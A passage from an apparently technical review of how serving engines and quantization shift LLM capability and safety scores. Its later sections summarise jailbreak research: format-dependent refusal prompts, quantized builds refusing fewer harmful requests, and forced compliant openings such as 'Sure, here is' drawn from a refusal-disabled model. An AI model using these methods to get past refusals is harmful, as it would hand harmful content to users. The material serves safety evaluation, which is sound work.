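The other three rows concern optimisations that change the arithmetic or the handling of ties. *Prefix caching* reuses earlier work on prompts with the same beginning, so the engine processes a prompt in different pieces, which changes the order of addition. *CUDA graphs* record a sequence of GPU operations and replay it as a unit to save time. Turning them off changed some scores but not others.

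The tie-breaking problem is specific to LMDeploy. When two tokens have exactly equal FP16 scores, PyTorch, the library beneath Transformers, chooses the one with the lower ID. LMDeploy used a parallel kernel whose choice depended on the timing of GPU threads. Thread timing can therefore change a reply, though here it affects the choice between tied tokens, not the order of a sum.

None of these features consistently raised or lowered scores. Pape and colleagues also compared the engines' calculations layer by layer and found that small differences built up across layers, with no single layer responsible. These differences arise partly because llama.cpp and Ollama add up intermediate products in FP32, while the reference works in FP16.

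Much of the contrast between the two columns comes from the difference in test size. One GPQA question is worth 0.51 points, so the largest effect of prefix caching, 3.54 points, is a net change of seven questions. The largest effect on GSM8K, 1.06 points, is 14 questions out of 1,319.

Drift has little effect on DeepSeek's scores on GSM8K, the longer test. With Ollama excluded and LMDeploy's extra token removed, the five remaining implementations score between 78.24% and 78.47%, a difference of three questions. On GPQA, the same five range from 31.31% to 35.86%, a difference of 4.55 points, or nine questions. If each engine's answer to every GPQA question independently had a one-in-three chance of being correct, the standard deviation of a score would be √(0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 198) ≈ 3.3 points, so a nine-question range is unsurprising.

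### Effects on rankings

Despite these shifts, the five models ranked in the same order as in Transformers in 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and test. Pape and colleagues point out that this is unsurprising where the models' scores are far apart.

The exception was GPQA in LMDeploy, where two models swapped order. Qwen3 4B led DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B by 35.86% to 33.33% (71 correct answers to 66) in Transformers, but trailed it by 35.35% to 35.86% (70 to 71) in LMDeploy. Pape and colleagues restored Qwen3 4B's lead by patching the rule LMDeploy uses to choose between tied tokens, after which the scores were 34.85% and 32.32% (69 to 64).

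The maximum figure matters when comparing a score with a published one, because an engine with a bad default can make a model look much worse than it is. If every model runs in the same engine, the ranking result is more relevant: large gaps will normally survive, but a lead of a few questions may not.

Using the same engine for every model can still put some models at a disadvantage, because a default can hurt one model and not another. Ollama had the worst average rank over all twenty combinations but the best for Qwen3 30B. Transformers had the best overall average rank, but it was the sole leader in only seven combinations, and a bootstrap analysis did not show that it was better than any other single engine. Pape and colleagues recommend choosing the engine before seeing the scores, because an evaluator who chose it afterward could raise a particular result.

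For the second evaluator, who has the 30-billion-weight model, the relevant comparison is between vLLM and llama.cpp. With Qwen3 30B in FP16, moving from vLLM to llama.cpp changed the score by 0.02 points on GSM8K, 0.3 on SimpleQA, 2.3 on GPQA and −2.0 on LiveCodeBench. vLLM's standard deviation across seeds was about 1.5 points on the last two tests. A two-point fall on either of these short tests would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of her 4-bit weights, but the same fall on GSM8K would be hard to attribute to the engine. If she had used Ollama, her GPQA score would have been 5.3 points higher than with vLLM, even before quantization.

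### Other GPUs, batches and temperatures

Pape and colleagues repeated the GSM8K runs for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on an L40. The spreads were 11.5 and 17.2 points, slightly wider than on the H100. When the engine stayed the same, switching GPUs changed none of the twelve scores by more than one point. This fits the variation of about one point that Yuan and colleagues measured on MATH500.

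The spreads were nearly the same at a temperature of 0.7 as under greedy decoding, so averaging over sampled replies does not remove them, although it works well against the random-looking variation between GPUs. When the prompt or penalty is wrong, repeated sampling gives a better estimate of how the model performs with that error, but the estimate is still too low.

The team repeated the experiment with a batch size of four, leaving out llama.cpp and Ollama, which it says lack native support for batched generation. The spread among the other four implementations was 0.22 points for Llama and 4.55 for DeepSeek. LMDeploy's extra token probably explains most of the DeepSeek spread.

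### Jailbreak scores

Pape and colleagues also ran the two models on JailbreakBench, which tests whether adversarial prompts can get a model to comply with harmful requests. They used twelve seeds and had GPT-4o-mini judge the replies. The score is the attack success rate, so lower is safer. Llama 3.1 8B resisted almost all attacks in every engine, with a rate of 2.0% in vLLM. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B had a rate of 51.8% in vLLM, and its rate differed by 8.9 percentage points between the safest and least safe engines.

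This is weaker evidence than the mathematics results. JailbreakBench's standard set has only 100 harmful requests, so 8.9 points is about nine requests. Pape and colleagues do not describe the attack prompts in detail, and they did not repeat their search for causes on this test. The gap could come from an extra token, the repetition penalty, numerical drift or some mixture of these. The result does show that one engine's attack success rate is an unreliable guide to another's for a model that is already easy to attack.

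Changing only the number format can also change whether a model refuses a prompt. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that a model refuses in one format and answers in another. They found them for most of the harmful requests they tried, even between bf16 and FP16. They optimised the prompts to produce this disagreement, so the search's success rate does not indicate how often ordinary prompts would produce it. Both this finding and the JailbreakBench result show that a model with the same weights may not always refuse the same prompts.

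### Independent tests of the serving software

In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions with smaller models. They tested three models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights on six benchmarks of factual knowledge and social bias. They compared direct calls to Transformers with four alternatives: Hugging Face's "pipeline" wrapper, the LangChain wrapper, vLLM and Ollama. The table gives the absolute difference from the direct calls under greedy decoding, averaged over 14 measures, in points on a 100-point scale.

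| Model | Pipeline | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Here too, the effect depends heavily on the model, and Llama's score again drops the most in Ollama. LangChain used the same weights and engine as the direct calls, so its 4.9-point difference for Llama must come from the way it handles the prompt.

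Masoudian and colleagues attribute vLLM's 2.5-point difference for Qwen2.5 to the engine's kernels. This is doubtful because rounding should change answers in both directions and affect all three models, but the difference was statistically significant on 10 of 11 measures for Qwen2.5 and on none for the other two models. The greedy settings they list do not include a repetition penalty, so a default penalty that one engine applies and another ignores would explain the difference equally well.

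Masoudian and colleagues also ran each framework with its own default settings. The pipeline wrapper, which matched the direct calls exactly under greedy decoding, now differed significantly in 19 of 33 comparisons. They attributed about 39% of the variability under default settings to the framework, and the rest to sampling noise and differing default parameters.

### Requests that never reach the model

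Software can also produce a score for a model that never ran. *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) studies tool calls, the structured requests a coding agent makes to have its software open a file or run a command. The agent's software sends the server a list of available tools. The server writes the list into the prompt, then has to recognise any tool call in the model's text and convert it back into structured form. Both steps happen outside the model's weights.

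The same request met with different treatment in four engines:

| Model | Ollama | llama.cpp | vLLM, default | SGLang, default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | structured call | structured call | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | plain text | plain text | refused | plain text |
| Phi-3-mini | refused | plain text | refused | plain text |
| Gemma-3-270m | refused | plain text | not tested | not tested |

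Ollama rejected requests to Phi-3 and Gemma-3 because their templates lacked a flag for tool support, although the same weights files ran in llama.cpp. vLLM rejected every request until the operator set two launch options. The agent software that Tang and Zheng used logged each rejection as an ordinary reply containing a generic error message. A script that counted valid tool calls would therefore have scored Phi-3 and Gemma-3 at 0%, even though neither had generated any text.

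When the server accepted the request, the instructions in the prompt made a large difference. Adding a plain-text list of tools and an example of the format raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's rate of valid calls from 23% to 82%, and Llama-3.2-3B's from 60% to 82%. With text alone and no structured channel, Qwen's rate was 84% but Llama's fell to 44%, because Llama can produce structured calls and the text format did not use that ability.

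These rates are rough because they come from only eight episodes per model at a temperature of 1.0. The 95% interval for the smallest Qwen model ran from 9% to 59%. That model's rate was 34% with episodes weighted equally but 85% with turns weighted equally, because a single episode of 41 repeated calls dominated the total. The refusals are much firmer evidence, since they recurred on two further tasks, though Tang and Zheng link them to one release of Ollama.

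In a table of scores, the refusals and the extra start token can both look like a weakness of the model, but both are easy to find by inspecting what the server received and returned. Tang and Zheng recommend comparing models through one fixed interface, although their Llama result shows that a fixed interface is not necessarily neutral.

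## Experiments on quantization and capability scores

A carefully made 8-bit or 4-bit build usually scores within about one point of its 16-bit original on average, a much smaller difference than a bad engine default can cause. The losses are larger for small models, for hard reasoning problems and below 4 bits. Even when the average barely changes, several percent of the individual answers often differ.

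### Llama 3.1 in three formats

Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. They compared bf16 with three formats:

- FP8 rounds both weights and activations to 8-bit floating-point numbers, with plain round-to-nearest.
- INT8 rounds both to 8-bit integers and uses GPTQ for the weights. The 70B model also needed SmoothQuant, which moves some of the difficulty of rounding from the activations to the weights.
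- INT4 stores the weights as 4-bit integers, made with GPTQ in groups of 128, and leaves the activations in 16 bits.

The table shows the change in each score from bf16, in points. Leaderboard V1 is an average over an older set of academic tests, and Leaderboard V2 is an average over a harder set. HumanEval tests programming, and RULER tests the use of long texts, up to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Format | Leaderboard V1 | Leaderboard V2 | HumanEval | RULER |
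|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | FP8 | −0.5 | +0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 8B | INT8 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| 8B | INT4 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| 70B | FP8 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 70B | INT8 | −0.1 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| 70B | INT4 | −0.4 | −1.1 | +0.8 | −1.1 |
| 405B | FP8 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.2 | not run |
| 405B | INT8 | −0.6 | −0.8 | +0.1 | not run |
| 405B | INT4 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.7 | not run |

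The V2 column is a fairer test than V1 because Kurtić and colleagues tuned their quantization settings on V1 and used V2 as a check. Many of the differences, including the apparent gains, are too small to interpret. The clearest pattern is on long texts, where INT4 lost more than either 8-bit format at both sizes tested.

Kurtić and colleagues summarise their results as *recovery*, the quantized score divided by the original. The lowest average recovery on either leaderboard was 96.1%, for the 8B model in INT4 on V2. The original score was only 27.6, so this 3.9% drop was a loss of 1.1 points.

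They did not test agents, and they name multilingual tasks as a gap, since the damage could vary with the language.

### The same bit width, different builds

These results are for well-tuned quantized models. For a 405B model in INT8, Kurtić and colleagues found a 0.7-point drop on Leaderboard V2, while an earlier study by Lee and colleagues found a ten-point drop. Kurtić and colleagues attribute the difference to tuning.

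The choice between GPTQ and AWQ is also unsettled. With the 8B model in 4 bits, GPTQ scored 49.8 and AWQ 50.1 on academic tests, but on chat and programming GPTQ averaged 52.3 and AWQ 49.4, against 53.7 for the original model. Earlier comparisons had favoured AWQ or found a tie. Kurtić and colleagues attribute the difference to a better rule for clipping extreme weights, better sample text and the addition of open-ended tests. However, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) recommend AWQ for reasoning models in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*.

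Sometimes a quantized build fails outright. Kaya made three 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B, all averaging 4.50 bits per weight, and measured how much less probability each assigned to the original model's replies. The loss per token, in natural-log units (nats), rose by 0.080 with AWQ, 0.144 with round-to-nearest and 9.335 with GPTQ. A rise of 9.335 means the typical probability of each token fell by a factor of about 11,000. Keeping some layers at 6 bits did not fix the GPTQ build. The same GPTQ software produced a working build of Llama-3.2-3B, with a rise of 0.043.

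### Reasoning models and hard problems

Long chains of reasoning give rounding errors more chances to affect the answer. Kurtić and colleagues tested six reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 20 sampled replies per question. The table shows the change in score, in points, from bf16 to INT4.

| Model | AIME'24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −5.5 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −3.2 |
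| Qwen 7B | −2.3 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −1.1 |
| Llama 8B | −3.0 | −0.3 | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| Qwen 14B | −0.7 | +0.3 | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Qwen 32B | −1.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Llama 70B | −2.2 | −0.1 | −1.6 | −1.2 |

Quantization lowers the smallest model's scores the most, and it lowers scores more on AIME's competition problems than on the easier MATH500. Liu and colleagues likewise found larger losses on harder problems, with losses on 120 AIME problems up to four times as large as on GSM8K's school mathematics. They also found that quantization lowered the scores of QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, more than those of the distilled models.

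Losses grow quickly below 4 bits. When Liu and colleagues quantized a 1.5B model with AWQ, its average score fell from 48.7 to 47.4 at 4 bits and to 32.1 at 3 bits.

The second evaluator, with her 4-bit copy of a 30-billion-weight model, might therefore expect quantizing the weights to lower her score by about a point, if her Q4_K_M file is as good as these GPTQ builds. That drop is no larger than the one-point standard deviation per run suggested earlier for a change of hardware on a 500-question test.

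Quantized models may lose some accuracy because they keep reasoning after reaching the right answer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that in up to 52% of failures, the quantized model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Quantization changed the probabilities most at words such as "Wait" and "But", where the reasoning can branch. Unquantized models can also abandon right answers, so quantization does not account for the full 52%. Liu and colleagues found that aggressive quantization lengthened replies, especially in small models, but that replies did not lengthen in builds that lost little accuracy.

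Some larger reported losses need more caution. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) tested GPTQ on five models with 7 to 8 billion weights. On the multiple-choice tests, no 8-bit build lost more than 1.9% of its original score. At 4 bits, BioMistral-7B lost 19.7% on MedMCQA, a medical entrance exam, falling from 21.3 to 17.1 points, but both scores are worse than guessing on four-option questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 17.8% on the same test in 16 bits but 53.3% on another medical exam, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the answer extraction. The largest overall loss on open-ended questions, from 0.494 to 0.380 for Llama-3.1-8B, also needs caution because each model graded its own replies, so quantization changed the grader too.

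### Sixty flips and a one-point loss

A *flip* is a test item answered correctly in one run and incorrectly in another. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term in a study of compressed language models. It compared six quantization schemes on seven tests. Accuracy stayed within two points of the 16-bit original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions in bf16 and again in 4 bits:

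| | 4-bit correct | 4-bit wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 correct | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| bf16 wrong | 25 | 275 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls only from 70% to 69%, although 60 answers have flipped, because the 35 new errors and 25 new successes mostly cancel out. A reader who sees only the two scores might assume that quantization affected ten questions.

The table also omits changes from one wrong answer to another, which Dutta and colleagues leave out of their flip count. Including them would raise the count on MMLU, a large multiple-choice knowledge test, by 43%, which in this example would mean about 86 changed answers.

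*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports a real case in which the changes came even closer to cancelling out. It used Qwen2.5-7B as a judge that picks the better of two replies. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions, 94 in one direction and 96 in the other, so its accuracy moved by only 0.07 percentage points. Abbas and colleagues tested eight small models on TruthfulQA and found that 4-bit NF4 quantization flipped between 2.9% and 8.1% of the answers, but none of the shifts was statistically significant.

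Dutta and colleagues explain that as many answers improve as get worse because wrong answers are much easier to change. When they quantized Llama2-70B to 4 bits with the bitsandbytes library, 5.0% of its correct MMLU answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones. Without this difference, more answers would usually get worse than improve, because a model usually has more correct answers than wrong ones and a random change to a wrong answer has only about a one-in-three chance of landing on the correct option. The wrong answers that changed also became correct somewhat more often than chance, since the model does not assign equal probability to all the alternatives.

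Fewer bits usually meant more flips, but for Yi-34B, 8-bit SmoothQuant changed 36.4% of the correct MMLU answers, while 4-bit AWQ changed only 3.4%. Dutta and colleagues ran SmoothQuant in TensorRT and every other method in Transformers, so the engine may account for some of the difference.

How much flips matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement, and report that builds with many flips also did worse on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation judged by GPT-4. They concede that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely matches the intended use. A flip count measures how closely a build matches the original, and a build can differ from the original without being worse. The count also includes any flips caused by a different engine or batch.

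### Close calls flip first

Most flips occur on questions where the original model was nearly undecided. Dutta and colleagues measured the *top margin*, the gap in probability between the best and second-best options. For Llama2-70B on MMLU, it averaged 0.758 when the answer was correct and 0.434 when it was wrong. This also explains why more answers flip on hard tests. 4-bit bitsandbytes flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU but only 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense.

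*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) shows that flips in a decision model called Clef-flash were concentrated on questions where the original model was less confident. The original gave its preferred option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions. Those questions contained all of the flips in the 8-bit Q8_0 build, 98% in FP8, 90% in Q4_K_M and 86% in NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. NVFP4 flipped 11 even of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident.

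The simplest model of this process treats quantization as noise. *The Vulnerability Window* writes the new margin as the old margin m plus a random error with standard deviation σ. If the error follows a bell curve, the chance of a flip is

Φ(−|m| ÷ σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of half a σ flips 31% of the time, one with a margin of one σ 16%, and one with a margin of two σ only 2.3%. In six reward models, which score replies for use in training, between 88.9% and 100% of flips had margins below two σ. The formula worked less well for language models acting as judges. It predicted that 23.6% of Qwen2.5-3B's decisions would flip, and 37.6% did.

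Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) offer another account in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. According to Kaya, their study of sixteen models found that quantization shrinks the margins rather than adding random noise. Shrinking a margin does not reverse a decision unless the margin passes zero, but it makes any remaining noise more likely to reverse it. For example, noise of 0.5 flips 2.3% of decisions when the margin is 1.0, and 11.5% when the margin shrinks to 0.6.

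The evidence is mixed on whether quantization shrinks margins. *HiFA4* (2026), which quantizes the attention calculation to 4 bits, found that direct quantization narrowed the margins even on questions that every version answered correctly. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) found no such tendency among close calls, where compression reduced the margin 50.4% of the time. Both findings could be right, since a confident answer has more margin to lose than a close call.

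### Estimating flips without counting them

Felicio asked whether the change in a model's probabilities could predict how many of its decisions flip. She compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals, counting a flip whenever the most probable next token changed. Each copy read the same text as its original, so an early flip could not alter the text used for later predictions.

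The best predictor was *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the compressed copy gives them 0.46, 0.49 and 0.05, the total variation is (0.04 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.04. The share of tokens that flipped was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and for 95% of the copies the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29. At an average of 0.04, about 4% of the tokens would typically flip.

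Published comparisons more often report the *KL divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by the original's. The share of tokens that flip is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, but the multiplier ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across models and texts. A KL divergence of 0.01 could therefore mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens flip.

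When two quantized copies of the same model were tested on the same text, the one with the lower KL divergence had fewer flips in all but 0.2% of pairs. Across different models and texts, KL divergence put 10.8% of pairs in the wrong order and total variation 1.3%, which limits comparisons between reports. In a later test with working quantized builds instead of simulated ones, the ratio for total variation stayed in its usual range for 37 of 38 builds, though it averaged about 0.91 on code for one model.

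Neither measure can replace a task score. Felicio pruned two copies of Gemma-3-4B, each with a different method. Pruning deletes weights instead of rounding them. The two copies had nearly the same flip rate on GSM8K text, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Counting changed tokens also does not show how the changes build up over a long reply.

### What perplexity hides

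Developers of quantized builds often report *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts a sample of text (lower is better). It is e raised to the average loss per token, where the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token.

Average loss can hide changes just as accuracy does. If quantization changes the losses of two tokens from 1 and 3 to 0.5 and 3.5, the average is still 2 and the perplexity is still 7.39, although each token's probability has changed by a factor of 1.65. Dutta and colleagues found that the errors of quantized models looked much like symmetric noise of this kind. Abbas and colleagues also cite work by Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) in which knowledge-intensive tasks revealed drops in performance that perplexity missed.

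Perplexity also depends on the unit of text. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, a shared database of evaluation results, identify perplexity as a score that varies with the software's implementation. One source of variation is whether the software divides the total loss by the number of tokens or the number of words. Consider a Llama-2-7B perplexity of 5.47 per token, on text with about 1.28 tokens per word:

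- per token, the loss is ln 5.47 ≈ 1.70, and e^1.70 ≈ 5.47
- per word, the loss is 1.70 × 1.28 ≈ 2.17, and the perplexity is about 8.79

The same model making identical predictions can have a perplexity of 5.47 or 8.79, depending on the unit. A reader who compared a bf16 figure of 5.47 with a 4-bit figure of 8.79 would see severe degradation where there may be none. The unit also affects the size of a real change. If quantization adds 0.02 to the loss per token, the first figure rises by 0.11 and the second by 0.23. Perplexities are comparable only when the text, tokenizer, unit and context length are the same.

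It is mainly useful as a quick check for broken builds. It would have exposed Kaya's failed GPTQ file immediately, but it could not have shown whether his working builds refused the same requests as the original.

### Models released in 4 bits

So far bf16 has been the reference because the developers released their models in that format. But OpenAI's gpt-oss models come in MXFP4, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking comes in INT4. MXFP4 stores 4-bit floating-point numbers in blocks of 32 that share a scale, so it averages 4.25 bits per weight.

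For these models, the low-precision file is the original, and converting it to bf16 recovers no lost detail. For example, Kaya's MXFP4 version of Qwen2.5-3B failed to end its turn and invented the user's next message in 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts. After he converted the weights back to bf16, it still did so in 8.5%.

Kaya's build is weak evidence about the quality of gpt-oss, because he rounded a finished bf16 model. A developer can instead simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it, which is called *quantization-aware training*. Felicio compared Gemma-3 models trained this way with ordinary 4-bit builds. The quantization-aware models' KL divergence from the bf16 model was 0.29 to 0.57 times that of the ordinary builds. Their flip rate was 0.55 to 0.77 times as high, which is what the square-root relation predicts.

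The headline run for a model released at low precision should normally use the released file, with a bf16 conversion as a supplementary run. To compare either run with the developer's published score, an evaluator also needs to know the precision used for that score, which can't be inferred from the format of the download. A third-party Q4_K_M copy of an MXFP4 model has been rounded twice, so a drop in that copy's score could come from the second rounding even if the released file is sound.

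## Experiments on quantization and safety scores

Some studies of quantized chat models have found that 4-bit builds refuse far fewer of the requests that their originals refused. Others have found almost no change, and some builds refuse more than their originals. The effect depends on the particular build, and bit width and capability scores predict it poorly.

### Audits that disagree

Kharinaev and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, tested 66 quantized variants of four models. A language model judged the replies, and the team checked its judgments against human labels. According to Kaya's summary, no quantization method was consistently the safest. Twagirayezu and Mitra add that closed-book reasoning tests understated the trade-off between safety and performance in this study.

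*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether good quality scores after quantization can justify skipping safety tests. The study covers 45 quantized builds of six models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. Each build answered about 468 safety prompts, which tested refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias. Another 735 prompts tested quality and capability. Gemma 3 12B, a language model, judged the safety replies. For each type of build, the table shows the largest change in judged refusal, in either direction, and how many builds failed Kadadekar's combined safety checks.

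| Type | Builds | Largest change in refusal (points) | Builds rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 | 3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 | 4 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 | 5 |

Kadadekar also measured refusal by matching patterns in the text. On that measure, refusal fell by as much as 68.2 points, in a GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B. In nine builds, seven of them AWQ or GPTQ, refusal fell by at least ten points while quality fell by no more than two points or rose. An evaluator who checked only quality would probably have approved all nine.

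The largest of these losses may not come from quantization alone. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in llama.cpp through Ollama, the AWQ builds in AutoAWQ and the GPTQ builds in AutoGPTQ. The study has one baseline per model, apparently from the GGUF series, so the AWQ and GPTQ figures probably also reflect a change of software. The GPTQ build that lost 68.2 points on refusal also gained 8.5 points on BERTScore, which compares a reply with a reference text. Rounding errors rarely improve a model that much, but a different prompt or chat template could change both scores.

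A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. All nine builds stayed on the list under its labels. This makes an error by the first judge less likely, but both judges read the same replies, so their agreement cannot rule out a fault in how the software produced those replies. The two measures of refusal differed by 65 points for a Q4_K_M build of Mistral 7B.

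Prasad and Pal (2026) reported a much more reassuring result in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine models from six families in FP16, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ, each at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Six judge models scored about 322,000 replies. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. Safety declined most clearly in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

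Temperature was a larger risk than quantization in that study. At a temperature of 1.0, the measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% for vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate changed little. Quantization and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects.

Abbas and colleagues found that NF4 quantization made their eight models below 2 billion weights slightly less safe on average. They combined automated labels with human ones and estimated that quantization raised harmful compliance with AdvBench's requests from 28.0% to 30.6%. Results varied widely between models. The share of requests not refused rose by 18.5 percentage points for SmolLM2-1.7B but by only 0.4 for Llama-3.2-1B.

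That last figure makes it less likely that Kadadekar's result for Llama 3.2 1B reflects a general weakness of the model at 4 bits. The result could be specific to the AWQ and GPTQ builds, or to the software that ran them. AWQ alone is not enough to explain it, since Prasad and Pal used AWQ for all their 4-bit builds.

Models that refuse nearly every harmful request have fewer borderline responses for quantization to change, which may explain why the scores changed most for models with weaker refusal. But Gemma-3-1B's non-refusal rate rose by 6.2 points at 4 bits, even though the model refused 90.8% of the AdvBench requests in FP16.

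### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya investigated why such audits disagree. He compared 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with their bf16 originals on identical prompts, using round-to-nearest with groups of 64 as the main format. He fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them. The plan is in a private repository, not a public registry, so readers have to ask him for the dated history.

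The experiments had two settings:

- In the *forced start*, the model received one of 562 harmful requests, and Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. The tokens came from a copy of the same model whose refusals he had disabled.
- In the *free start*, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts from a collection called WildJailbreak and chose its own opening.

A second language model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked. The table shows the percentage-point difference in the rate of compliant replies between the 4-bit build and bf16.

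| Setting | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |

Two of these shifts were statistically significant. With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of prompts at 4 bits and 18.0% in bf16. With a free start, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts at 4 bits and 45.0% in bf16. Testing only one model or one setting could therefore have shown a loss of safety, a gain or no change.

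Kaya also made 8-bit builds to serve as null builds. These builds left the models' predictions on ordinary text almost unchanged, but 3.0% to 10.1% of the forced-start labels differed from bf16's. The label changes largely cancelled out, so the rates moved by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points. In the free start, the rate for Llama-3.2-3B shifted by −1.3 points with the 8-bit build, far less than with the 4-bit build.

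Human labels gave a larger estimate for Qwen2.5-3B's forced start, +19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4). Kaya labelled 400 pairs of replies without knowing which build had produced which reply. He labelled every pair in which the judge had rated the two replies differently, plus small random samples of the rest. Among the pairs the judge had rated differently, he judged only the 4-bit reply harmful in 34 and only the bf16 reply harmful in 9.

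Those 25 extra cases account for only 4.4 of the 19.4 points. Most of the remainder must come from about five pairs in which the judge found neither reply harmful. Kaya labelled 25 of the 393 pairs in that group, so each labelled pair represents about 16 prompts, or 2.8 points. The human labels are therefore good evidence for the direction of the shift but not for its size. Kaya was also the only annotator.

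He chose Llama-3.2-3B for the confirmatory free-start test because it had shifted by −14.5 points on 200 development prompts. Both its shift and Qwen3-4B's were smaller on the 400 new prompts, so the development results alone would have led to overestimates. Llama-3.2-3B's shift was still clear, but Qwen3-4B's fell from +10.0 to +3.8 points and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

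The effects also depend on how the reply begins. When Kaya forced the opening "Sure, here is" on the 400 jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B's shift was only −1.3 points. Qwen2.5-3B showed no increase on those prompts either, so its forced-start shift may occur only with a more compliant opening or a particular kind of request.

### Changing the pattern of the rounding error

When quantization shifts a model's behaviour, the direction of the shift might depend on the exact rounding errors E, or any change to the weights W as large as E might shift that model's behaviour in the same direction.

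To separate them, Kaya built 16-bit models with artificial errors. Take the weight of 0.034 that a 4-bit grid stores as 0.03, an error of −0.004:

- The sign-reversed build uses W − E, so the weight becomes 0.038.
- The half-size and double-size builds use W + ½E and W + 2E, so it becomes 0.032 or 0.026.
- A shuffled build gives the weight an error that belongs to another weight in its group of 64.
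- A Gaussian build gives it a random error from a bell curve, scaled so that the errors in each row of weights have the same overall size as before.

As a check, a 16-bit model with the real error added to its weights (W + E) reproduced both shifts to within 1.4 points. The table gives each build's difference from bf16 in percentage points.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
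|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three builds) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three builds) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The size of the error did not determine the direction of the shift, because the shuffled, Gaussian and sign-reversed builds did not all move the same way as the real one. The six random builds averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, and reversing the error reversed the estimated effect. Size did matter when the error pattern was fixed, as the shift grew almost in proportion when Kaya scaled up the real error.

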